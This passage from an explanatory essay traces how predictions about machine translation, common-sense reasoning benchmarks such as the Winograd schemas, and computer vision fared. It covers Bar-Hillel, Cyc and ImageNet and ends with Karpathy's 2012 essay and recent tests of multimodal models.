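The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Part of its case was economic and would have held even if the output had been better, because there was no shortage of translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee was more careful than Bar-Hillel about the longer term. It thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation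 would come one day but said nobody knew when.

ALPAC recommended support for computational linguistics as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. But people remembered its verdict on translation, and funding for translation dried up some years before the wider fall in AI funding. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still running projects. The translation company Pangeanic says, however, that a group at Wayne State University carried on, and the Air Force kept using machine translation, moving to a new system called SYSTRAN in 1970.

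### Learning from translated text

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and began estimating translations from documents that people had already translated. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in English and French, which gave them a very large supply of matching sentences. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

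P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English, estimated from English text. P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would render e as f, estimated from the matched sentences.

Nobody had marked which French word matched which English one, so the program had to infer the matches. Given two pairs of phrases, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*, it first splits each French word equally between the two English words in the same pair. "House" gets half of *la* and half of *maison*, so its probabilities are ½ and ½. "The" gets half of *la* from each pair, half of *maison* and half of *fleur*, so its probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼. On the second pass, *maison* is therefore twice as likely to go with "house" as with "the", and the program divides it two to one. Each further pass strengthens the correct matches.

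Later systems learned short phrases as well as single words, and Google opened a free service of this kind in 2006. Statistical translation did without the encyclopedia because frequency and nearby words settle most ambiguities in practice. It can translate *luk* correctly in a list of vegetables, but it can't reliably handle the inkstand example unless the training text contains a very similar phrase.

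Bar-Hillel knew that people had proposed using statistics. He criticised those who overestimated statistical methods in a section of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which his argument was an appendix. But in 1960 no large store of translated text existed in machine-readable form, and no computer could have made much use of one.

Neural translation replaced the tables of words and phrases with a single network. In 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal trained networks that read a whole source sentence x, turned it into numbers and then produced the translation one word at a time. At each step the network estimates

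P(next word | words written so far, x)

and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that the human translator actually used. The first versions squeezed every sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length and did badly on long ones. The Montreal group added a mechanism called attention, with which the network gives each source word a weight every time it writes a word, so that it can draw on whichever part of the sentence matters at that moment. Google began moving its public service to neural translation in late 2016.

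The network's representation of a word like "pen" depends on the rest of the sentence, including the order of the words, so the two inkstand sentences no longer look alike. Words that people use in similar ways also end up with similar numbers, so an example about a crate affects how the network handles a box. If the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens helps to predict what translators write, training can build something equivalent into the network without anyone entering it.

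Translated documents contain little about toys, though, because so many of them are official papers. Language models removed this limit because they were trained mainly on untranslated text, including children's stories, furniture catalogues and advice for parents. This text is more or less the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible. People had already written much of it for one another, and a program could learn from it without anyone first sorting it into facts.

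### The ambiguous pen today

A current language model will almost certainly interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence about John's box as a playpen. This is weak evidence, because the sentence has appeared in textbooks and articles for over sixty years, usually with the answer, and was probably in the model's training data.

Better evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten of the strongest English-to-Russian systems on 465 deliberately difficult items in 13 categories. The translations were judged by the standards of a university course for professional translators. The systems did best on words with several meanings, averaging 97.0%. Eight of the ten made no mistakes in that category, so the other two must have averaged about 85%. The items are short tests rather than running text, but they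 pose the kind of problem that Bar-Hillel chose, and the best systems have largely solved it for this pair of languages.

The same systems did worst on idioms and other fixed expressions (80.4%) and on the meaning of verbs (81.4%). One item reads "They shuddered home under the hailstorm." A good Russian version had the people trudging home through the hail, hunched against the cold, while a poorer one had them arrive home trembling. Russian has no equivalent use of "shuddered" as a verb of motion, so the translator has to picture the scene and describe it afresh. That still takes knowledge of the world, though subtler knowledge than the size of a toy box. Manakhimova and colleagues compare the remaining errors to those of beginners on a translation course. Interpreting pronouns can take the same sort of knowledge, and researchers later built a separate test around them.

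### Disputed claims of human parity

In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Their judges had rated sentences one at a time and found no significant difference in quality. Other researchers soon objected that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in the language. They also found that professional translators preferred the human version when judging whole documents, where inconsistent names and poor connections between sentences are visible.

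The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main annual comparison, and its recent tests deal with both objections because the source texts are originals and the systems translate whole documents. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) still included "MT is Not Solved Yet" in its subtitle. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, with professional annotators judging 15 language pairs. The human translations made the top group in only six of the 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall.

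The results for nine of the fifteen languages do not show that machines now translate better than people in them, because the human entry in such a contest is one commissioned translation, which may not be very good. The organisers also chose kinds of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which left out contracts, patents and medical records. A high score on news and social media posts is little evidence of how well a system would translate a contract, where one wrong word can change what each party owes.

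Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest to translate. Speech was the hardest, probably because of errors in the automatic transcripts. But the English literary text was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the Japanese texts were two short stories from 1938 and 1942. The organisers had deliberately picked the hardest documents for news, speech and social media, and did not have enough literary text to do the same. The ranking therefore partly reflects how they chose the texts, a problem that was much more extreme in 1954.

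Automatic scoring is cheap enough to use every week, but it ranked the best systems poorly. The system that came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human judges. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned that such scores can favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality-scoring program to pick one. This would be an example of Goodhart's law.

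For a further 15 language pairs, including English into Bengali, Kannada and Marathi, the organisers had only automatic scores. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are worse off. Google's service covered about 240 of them in 2024, and a method that learns from text has little training data for languages that are rarely written down.

Human parity is also becoming harder to measure. WMT (2026) states that any reference translations in its 2026 test data will be machine output that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed, so systems cannot be compared with a translation that a person wrote from scratch. WMT plans to have people judge all the systems except obvious outliers. ALPAC had asked whether a physicist could follow the output at all, whereas WMT is considering tests of whether systems can keep to a formal tone, follow a client's glossary or reproduce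 internet slang.

### Was Bar-Hillel wrong?

Bar-Hillel was right that good translation depends on knowledge of the world and that nobody would supply that knowledge by hand. His forecast for "the foreseeable future" also held up well, since more than half a century passed before anyone could seriously claim to match human translators, even on news. Dostert's predicted three to five years had already passed when Bar-Hillel's paper appeared.

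But he also wrote, wrongly, that no "existing or imaginable program" could pick out the playpen. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, reporting that he and a growing minority were now quite certain that unaided machine translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even on scientific material. The WMT results are hard to reconcile with that. His mistake was to assume that knowledge could get into a machine only if a person put it there. People in the field had mentioned learning as an alternative as early as 1952, but the learning machines of the time were too primitive to make it a workable plan.

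In the same 1962 article he wrote that the field would stay stuck without "a radical change in the whole approach". This was a much better forecast, and the change came. But like other forecasts that a field needs a new idea, it didn't include a date.

Success at translation did not lead to success in the rest of AI, though the idea that language is AI-complete might have suggested it would. The neural translators of 2016 were useful to millions of people but could not answer a simple question about the text they had just translated. Translation research instead contributed to wider progress through a method. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a new network design built around attention, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Nearly all of today's leading language models are based on it.

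## Common-sense reasoning and the Winograd schema test

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean the kind of everyday knowledge needed to understand Bar-Hillel's toy-box sentence. It includes facts about objects, people and causes, such as that people who receive a large gift are usually grateful. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) defines it as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, for example that an object can't be in two places at once.

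John McCarthy made an early proposal for giving a machine such knowledge. In November 1958 he presented *Programs with Common Sense* at a symposium in England, and the proceedings appeared in 1959. The paper described the advice taker, a program he had not yet written. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky called it a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A person would state facts, and the program would work out what to do.

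McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that people can walk short distances, and that they can drive between places in the same county. It should deduce that the man ought to walk to his car and drive. Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He asked how the conclusion could follow, since the man might do better to call a taxi or cancel his flight. It was a good objection, because everyday conclusions hold only if nothing unusual interferes, and nobody can list in advance everything that might.

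By the early 1980s companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. McCarthy pointed out that they had almost none of the abilities that ordinary people share. One of them, MYCIN, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera it prescribed only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died first. In a passage that Lenat and colleagues quote, McCarthy called a better understanding of common sense "the key problem facing artificial intelligence". Lenat's team agreed, and thought that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up because programs lacked knowledge about the world.

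### Cyc

Douglas Lenat accepted Bar-Hillel's premise that people would have to supply this knowledge, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to supply it.

His team stored knowledge in frames, which are records with labelled slots. The frame for smelting listed metal ore and coke as inputs and blast furnaces as the location. It also classed smelting as an industrial process, so the program could look up facts about industrial processes in general. Nearly everything the team first wrote about irrigation applied to transport of any kind. After moving it to the transport frame, they could quickly add evaporation, the movement of clouds, and rain.

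Turning English into frames took judgement. One article mentioned that grebes, a family of diving birds, have small wings. The team found six possible meanings, including that the wings are short in absolute terms, short compared with those of other water birds, or short relative to the grebe's body. They gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

They then had to find what the writers had left out. Lenat and colleagues discuss two sentences that McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington was alive at the time and heard the news. Before a program could infer this, someone had to enter the facts that people react only to events they know about, that a person lives for a single unbroken period, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. The program needs the fact about fame because readers wouldn't expect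 Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died that day.

The team estimated the effort from the size of a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At one paragraph per worker per day, they expected data entry to take about 150 person-years, and they gave themselves roughly a decade.

The team did not know how much common-sense knowledge the articles would require. In late 1985 an average article still needed dozens of new common-sense frames. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about 0.1 per article, so the remaining 27,000 or so articles would add only 2,700 frames. If the rate stayed at two dozen per article, they would add about 650,000. The plan therefore relied on a guess that the rate would fall more than two-hundredfold. The team deserves credit for writing the guess down and for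 saying that it would be an interesting finding if the rate did not converge.

Cyc's knowledge base grew from about a million assertions in 1994 to 24.5 million by 2017. A history of the project on neonvagabond.xyz gives eventual totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The original 150 person-years covered only one encyclopedia, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the 2,000. Cyc found paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers search patient records. But Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments, and it never reached that stage.

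### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test of whether a program has common sense. He named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks-world program and whose thesis contained this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators.

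A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's best-known schema includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

This design makes many shortcuts no better than guessing. A program that always picks the nearer noun will choose the suitcase in both sentences and be right in one. The same is true of any clue that doesn't change when the special word does. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program relying on such clues will score 50% on average.

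Further rules excluded sentences whose special word gave away the answer. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast is also excluded, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The test's designers checked for such pairings by counting Google results. They thought the remaining sentences would require a program to reason about sizes, motives and so on.

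There was a gap in this argument. The rules excluded simple statistics about which words appear together, but a language model can estimate the probability of a whole stretch of text. To answer the trophy question, it can compare

P("is too large" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

P("is too large" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase")

and choose the candidate with the higher probability. If its training text contains enough sofas that were too large for the lift and drawers that were too small for the jumpers, the first probability may well come out higher even though nobody has ever written about this trophy. In 2011 no language model was good enough for this to work.

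### Slow progress, then very fast progress

In 2015 Ernest Davis, who had written most of the schemas, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed the field in *Communications of the ACM*. They argued that AI was advancing quickly in many areas but extremely slowly in common sense. Programs generally couldn't answer questions that people answer at once, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, or whether a polyester shirt would make a good salad.

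Davis and Marcus offered several explanations for the delay. Researchers had workable theories of a few subjects, such as time and categories, but almost none for most others. Situations that look simple require knowledge of several subjects at once. When a film producer in *The Godfather* wakes to find his horse's severed head in his bed, the audience needs to know about horses, affection and threats to understand what has happened. Many everyday situations are also individually rare, so a program that handles all the common ones will still fail often. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc after thirty years of work on it.

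The first contest seemed to support them. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explained that the challenge's simple questions could span many areas of everyday knowledge without requiring special training. But schemas were hard to write, and Davis managed only about three an hour, so the organisers began with 60 ordinary pronoun problems, many from children's books. Six programs entered in 2016, and the best got 58%. If all six had guessed at random between two candidates, the best would have scored that high about half the time. Commonsense Reasoning, the group promoting the challenge, offered the contest again in 2018 with a $25,000 prize, but the organisers cancelled it because nobody seemed likely to win.

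A straight line from 50% in 2011 through 58% in 2016 would have put programs at 92%, roughly the human score, in about 2037. Kocijan and colleagues report a different outcome. Chance is 50% on both the schemas and WinoGrande, a larger set from 2019.

| System | Year | Test | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best contest entry | 2016 | 60 pronoun problems | 58% | about 90% on a similar set |
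| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | Original schemas | 57.1% | 92% |
| First language models | 2018 | Original schemas | 63.7% | 92% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Original schemas | 70.7% | 92% |
| BERT, with extra training on pronouns | May 2019 | Original schemas | 72.5% | 92% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | November 2019 | Original schemas | 90.1% | 92% |
| GPT-3, with no extra training | 2020 | Original schemas | 88.3% | 92% |
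| RoBERTa | 2019 | WinoGrande | 79.1% | 94% |
| T5, with extra training on several tests | 2021 | WinoGrande | 91.3% | 94% |

The 92% figure for human accuracy comes from people who answered 143 of the schemas. Another study put human accuracy on the full set at 86.5% but didn't describe how it tested people. In 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy told one of the organisers that a smart graduate student with the right resources would probably work out how to solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work behind the May 2019 result.

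Programs came close to the human score within about two years of the first clear sign of progress. The assumption that progress would come from existing methods failed. The 2016 contest entries mostly used hand-built knowledge, and their scores were almost no guide to how well large language models would do.

### A harder version

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the new scores exaggerated what the models could do. They paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands of sentence pairs, had other workers check them, and kept 53,000 questions. They then searched for patterns that gave answers away. In one pair, William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was weak in one sentence and strong in the other. A program can work out who "he" is by matching the negative word with the less flattering description, without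 knowing anything about climbing.

To find such items automatically, the team trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of the numbers that RoBERTa, a language model, uses to represent each sentence. An item became a candidate for removal if at least three-quarters of the classifiers tested on it, without having trained on it, got it right. Repeating this process left 12,282 questions.

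People scored 94.0% on the filtered test. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 59.4% with a little training data and 79.1% with all of it. Part of its shortfall came from the filter, which had removed the questions that RoBERTa's own representation made easy. A test made this way will initially show a large gap between people and models, regardless of what the models can do.

The gap closed within two years. RoBERTa had also reached 90.1% on the original schemas after training on WinoGrande, the dataset meant to replace them. Kocijan and colleagues also found many faulty items. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

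### Had the test ever measured common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had helped to develop the challenge, concluded that it had not. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) argues that programs without human-level intelligence can exploit weaknesses in the challenge, as they can in the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for human in conversation.

Some schemas broke the rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker must get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so word association is enough to find the answer. Other researchers found 37 such items among the 273 in the standard set. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only 57%. These easy items could explain the best results from hand-written rules in 2018, but not a score of 90%.

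Leaked questions are a more serious worry. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large collection of training text contains 58.2% of the schemas and another about 30%. Leakage probably raised scores, but in GPT-3's case the effect seems to have been small. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, and the model did only 2.6% worse on the clean ones. Models also passed 90% on WinoGrande, even though the answers to its final test were kept private.

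Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran the test with controls for leaks and leftover patterns, and gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Scores fell significantly. Their result applies to models specially trained on such problems, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover later models that succeed without such training. When other researchers asked models to pick the correct explanation for an answer, models that had chosen the right noun often failed.

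Rewording a question is the most direct check, because a person who understands a sentence should also understand its paraphrase. Earlier studies had swapped the two nouns or changed the tense, and scores dropped. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased the WinoGrande validation set so that the missing noun came at the end, after removing 82 unsuitable items. Every model they tested did worse:

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
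|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

Random guessing would still score 50%, so the smaller Llama model lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Gevers and colleagues also found that memorised questions made little difference, which suggests the models relied on the form of the sentences.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The study scored models on the original wording by the probability they gave to the words after the noun, but on the paraphrases by the probability they gave to the noun itself, which also depends on how common that noun is. Three annotators unanimously accepted only 85% of a sample of paraphrases, so some were awkward. The scoring method matters, since Gemma 2 27B got 66% on the original wording in this study, while Google had reported 83.7%. All the models tested were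 also well behind the best models of 2025.

### Did the critics move the standard?

The complaint against the critics is that they set a test, waited for a machine to pass it and then said it was the wrong test. This complaint is a sharper version of Shapiro's point about tasks that stop counting as AI.

The best evidence for the complaint comes from the people who developed the challenge. Kocijan and colleagues write that they had believed solving it would let them build artificial agents capable of tasks thought unique to human intelligence. They had also expected a system with the knowledge to pass to know a good deal more. After programs passed, they changed their minds and wrote that this success was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reliable common sense.

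Other critics had never accepted the test, so they cannot be accused of moving the standard later. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques that solved it without solving the problem of understanding at all. A year later Craig Boutilier asked the test's creators whether a pass would really convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others wanted programs to explain their answers, but the organisers left this out because they had no clear way to grade explanations.

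Kocijan and colleagues blame their mistake on reasoning from people to machines. People use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the test's designers assumed that a machine would have to as well. Kocijan and colleagues also note that the schemas covered little of common sense. Only one involved reasoning about what somebody believes about another person's knowledge, and almost none touched on crafts or farming. A high score is therefore weak evidence of common sense in general.

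But they underrated the test as a sign of where the field was heading. In 2022 they suggested harder tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Larger and better-trained descendants of the language models that beat the schemas now do both routinely, though not perfectly. Passing the test did not prove that a machine had common sense, but the method that passed it could still improve a great deal.

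### Newer tests

Gevers and colleagues sorted the WinoGrande questions by the knowledge they require. They dropped causal knowledge as a category because every question turned out to need it. With the original wording, Llama 2 70B scored 77% on physical questions and 79% on social ones. On the paraphrased versions, it scored 73% and 68%, so its apparent strength on social questions depended more on the wording.

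SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions about everyday objects and people. The people who tried it averaged about 84%. The best model scored about 42% in late 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76% in November 2025. Most of the gap between models and people on this kind of written question closed in a little over a year.

Models did much worse with video. In June 2025 researchers at Meta released Minimal Video Pairs, which adapts Levesque's idea. Each item has two nearly identical clips and one question whose answer for one clip is the opposite of its answer for the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing would score 25%, people scored 92.9%, and the best openly available model scored 40.2%. In IntPhys 2, another Meta test from the same month, a model must tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that disappears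 while something hides it from view. Most models scored about 50%, the chance level, and people were almost perfect. A third test, CausalVQA, asks about causes and effects in ordinary footage. Models fell furthest behind people on questions about what would happen next, or what would have happened if something had been different.

Those results show a real weakness in the models available in mid-2025, but programs were also scoring close to chance on Winograd schemas less than two years before one reached 90%.

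## Computer vision and self-driving cars

Computer vision is the part of AI that aims to identify what is in a scene from the light values a camera records. Early researchers expected it to be fairly easy. After decades of failure, many of them concluded that it would stay hard, but researchers solved much of it soon afterward.

### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (1966), a memo by the MIT professor Seymour Papert, asked for "a significant part of a visual system" to be built over a summer. A popular story exaggerates this, saying that he asked his students to solve vision in that time. In July the program was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August it would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects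 by matching them against a list of known ones.

Papert divided the work among eleven people. Some wrote routines to measure colour and texture, and others wrote routines to join neighbouring points with the same surface into regions. Another group's routines traced the outline of each region and described its shape, so that a program could recognise a cylinder, for instance, from a round end and a side with two straight edges and two curved ones.

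The plan was reasonable given the evidence in 1966. People could describe each step, the steps looked separate enough for different workers to tackle, and programs had already solved calculus problems. The plan's weak point was finding the regions. In even light, a patch of constant colour usually matches one face of a plain brick, but a shadow can split the brick in two, and a red brick in front of a red wall merges with it. People can tell a shadow from an edge partly because they recognise the object, but Papert's program was supposed to find the edges before it recognised the object.

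The 1966 summer project did not solve computer vision. Leslie Lamport, one of the programmers and later a famous computer scientist, writes in *Summer Vision Programs* that the document describing his code is "of no technical interest". Three years later, Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) still described computer vision as work in progress.

### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the result was a shock. Reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec saw the same gap twenty years later, when his university had built computers that ranked among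 the world's top 100 chess players but no robot could reliably move the pieces on an ordinary board.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that what people find effortless is hardest for machines. Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals that saw and moved badly did not survive, so hundreds of millions of years of selection have made large parts of the brain very efficient at seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They think chess is hard because they notice the effort it takes, but they overlook the skill involved in seeing because everyone has it.

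Moravec also based a forecast on the paradox. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do the work of a human retina, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. By his estimate, the average computer of 1991 was a million times too slow to match human perception. Computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years, so closing the gap would take about forty. Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The hardware forecast was good, at least by his 1991 estimate, since graphics cards for home computers passed ten trillion operations a second by 2017.

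He was less successful at judging methods. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the previous decade's fads, along with expert systems and fuzzy logic, and said that each had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. That was a fair description of their record in robotics. But he also noticed that successful vision programs relied on massive numerical calculation, and neural networks turned out to be very good at using it.

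The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it doesn't reliably distinguish the problems that are hard for programs from the ones that are easy. Language evolved far more recently than sight, and programs struggled with it too. The explanation also doesn't predict when a problem will be solved, because engineers with enough data may quickly copy a skill that took a long time to evolve.

### The ImageNet contest

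The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, gave vision researchers a shared benchmark. Programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and then labelled photographs they had not seen. A program could make five guesses per photograph and made an error if none was correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the early results, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later ones.

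| Year | Winner's error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep neural network |
| 2016 | 3.0% | Deep neural networks |
| 2017 | 2.3% | Deep neural network |

The first two winners of the ImageNet contest summarised each patch of a photograph with hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of its edges, and trained a fairly simple program to classify photographs from those measurements. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that learned its own measurements. Its first layer slid small patterns over the picture and recorded where each one matched. Later layers looked for combinations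 of those matches, and training adjusted all 60 million numbers in the network together. The idea was decades old, but the labelled photographs and the graphics chips to process them were new.

The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. So the older methods had nearly stopped improving when the new one cut the error by more than a third.

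In early 2012, a forecaster had only two winning error rates from the ImageNet contest, 2.4 percentage points apart. A straight line through them reaches 5.1%, later the usual figure for human error, in about 2020, and a line through their log-odds reaches it in about 2026. A program actually got below 5.1% in February 2015. Two points make a poor trend, and the organisers had changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between the two contests. The winning error rates from 2012 to 2014, all from neural networks, would have given a much better forecast. They fell by nearly five points a year, and a straight line through them reaches 5.1% about four months after the 2014 contest. But the same line reaches zero in early 2016, while the real error rate levelled off above 2%.

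The 5.1% figure is the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* describes how Karpathy practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. A second person, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. "Human-level" on ImageNet therefore means as good as one well-practised graduate student at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

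Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 37% of Karpathy's errors involved fine distinctions, such as between the more than 120 kinds of dog, and in another 24% he did not realise that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at identifying dogs but had trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with colour-filtered photographs.

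*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports the first network to beat Karpathy, with an error rate of 4.94%, but cautions that this does not mean machines see better than people in general. Even on ImageNet, the margin was small compared with the uncertainty in an error rate measured on 1,500 photographs, which is more than half a percentage point. Later networks clearly outperformed him, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, notes that the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017 because it had essentially served its purpose.

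The ImageNet scores measured real progress on the kind of photograph people post online, but some people took them to mean that machines could see. Piekniewski (2016) objected in *Just how close are we to solving vision?* that researchers were "barely scratching the surface", and tested leading networks on video he had shot in streets and corridors. Stronger evidence came in 2019, when researchers at MIT and IBM photographed household objects from odd angles and in unusual rooms. The accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on these photographs.

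### Karpathy's photograph

Two years before he competed with GoogLeNet, Karpathy was very pessimistic about vision. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), he discusses a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, standing behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. In *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024), Eversberg identifies the place as a university locker room in Texas and the man as Obama's trip director.

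Karpathy wrote that a viewer who gets the joke must see that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and must know that a scale measures force, that the man cannot see the foot behind him, that people worry about their weight, and that he is about to be confused. The viewer also has to reason about what the onlookers think the man thinks, because they are laughing at the confusion they expect. The joke is slightly better because the culprit is the president.

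Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task. He doubted that a clever learning algorithm with more images and text would be enough, because nobody knew how to collect data about things like how scales work. He thought computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. He published the essay on 22 October 2012, the month AlexNet's victory became public, and mentioned ImageNet only as an example of how narrow the field's tests were.

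The approach he doubted worked much better than he expected. Developers trained networks, without robot bodies, on enormous numbers of captioned pictures and connected them to language models that had already learned a good deal about scales, presidents and embarrassment from text. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 in March 2023 included an example in which the model explained why a photograph of a phone with a bulky monitor plug in its charging port was funny.

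A 2026 model would very probably explain the Obama photograph too, but Karpathy's explanation has been online since 2012, so the model may have been trained on it. Less familiar pictures make a better test. In *I See What You Did There* (2026), a study of visual puns, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly explained the play on "Super Bowl" in a picture of a bowl of soup that is bowling. But when asked to list the two words and their meanings, it matched each meaning to the wrong word.

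*BanglaMemeX* (2026) shows where such models still fail. One of its Bangla memes uses a picture of Obama putting a medal on himself to joke about guests and the food they bring. GPT-5.2 recognised the self-congratulation but muddled the situation, and Grok-4.1 produced a moral about hard work that involved a light bulb. The study presents these answers as examples of failure, so they don't tell us how often the models go wrong. But they do show that the kind of problem Karpathy described remains when a joke depends on customs and a language that are less common in the training data.

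Current models can explain a joke about a foot on a scale, but they are weaker at some things that Karpathy might have expected to come first. When researchers tested general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini on standard vision tasks, including outlining objects and judging depth, none came close to the best specialist programs.

Karpathy gave no date, so nobody can score his essay as a forecast. He was right that understanding the picture takes an enormous amount of knowledge. His mistake was similar to Bar-Hillel's. He could not see how a machine would acquire that knowledge, and he treated this as evidence that acquiring it would take a very long time.

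By 2016 the mood had turned optimistic. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* quotes a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a leading deep-learning researcher, that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either now or soon. Karpathy had estimated that a person needs half a second to see why the photograph is funny, so Ng's rule applied to it, and its prediction proved fairly accurate. Driving also consists largely of split-second judgements, but the rule doesn't account for how reliable those judgements have to be.

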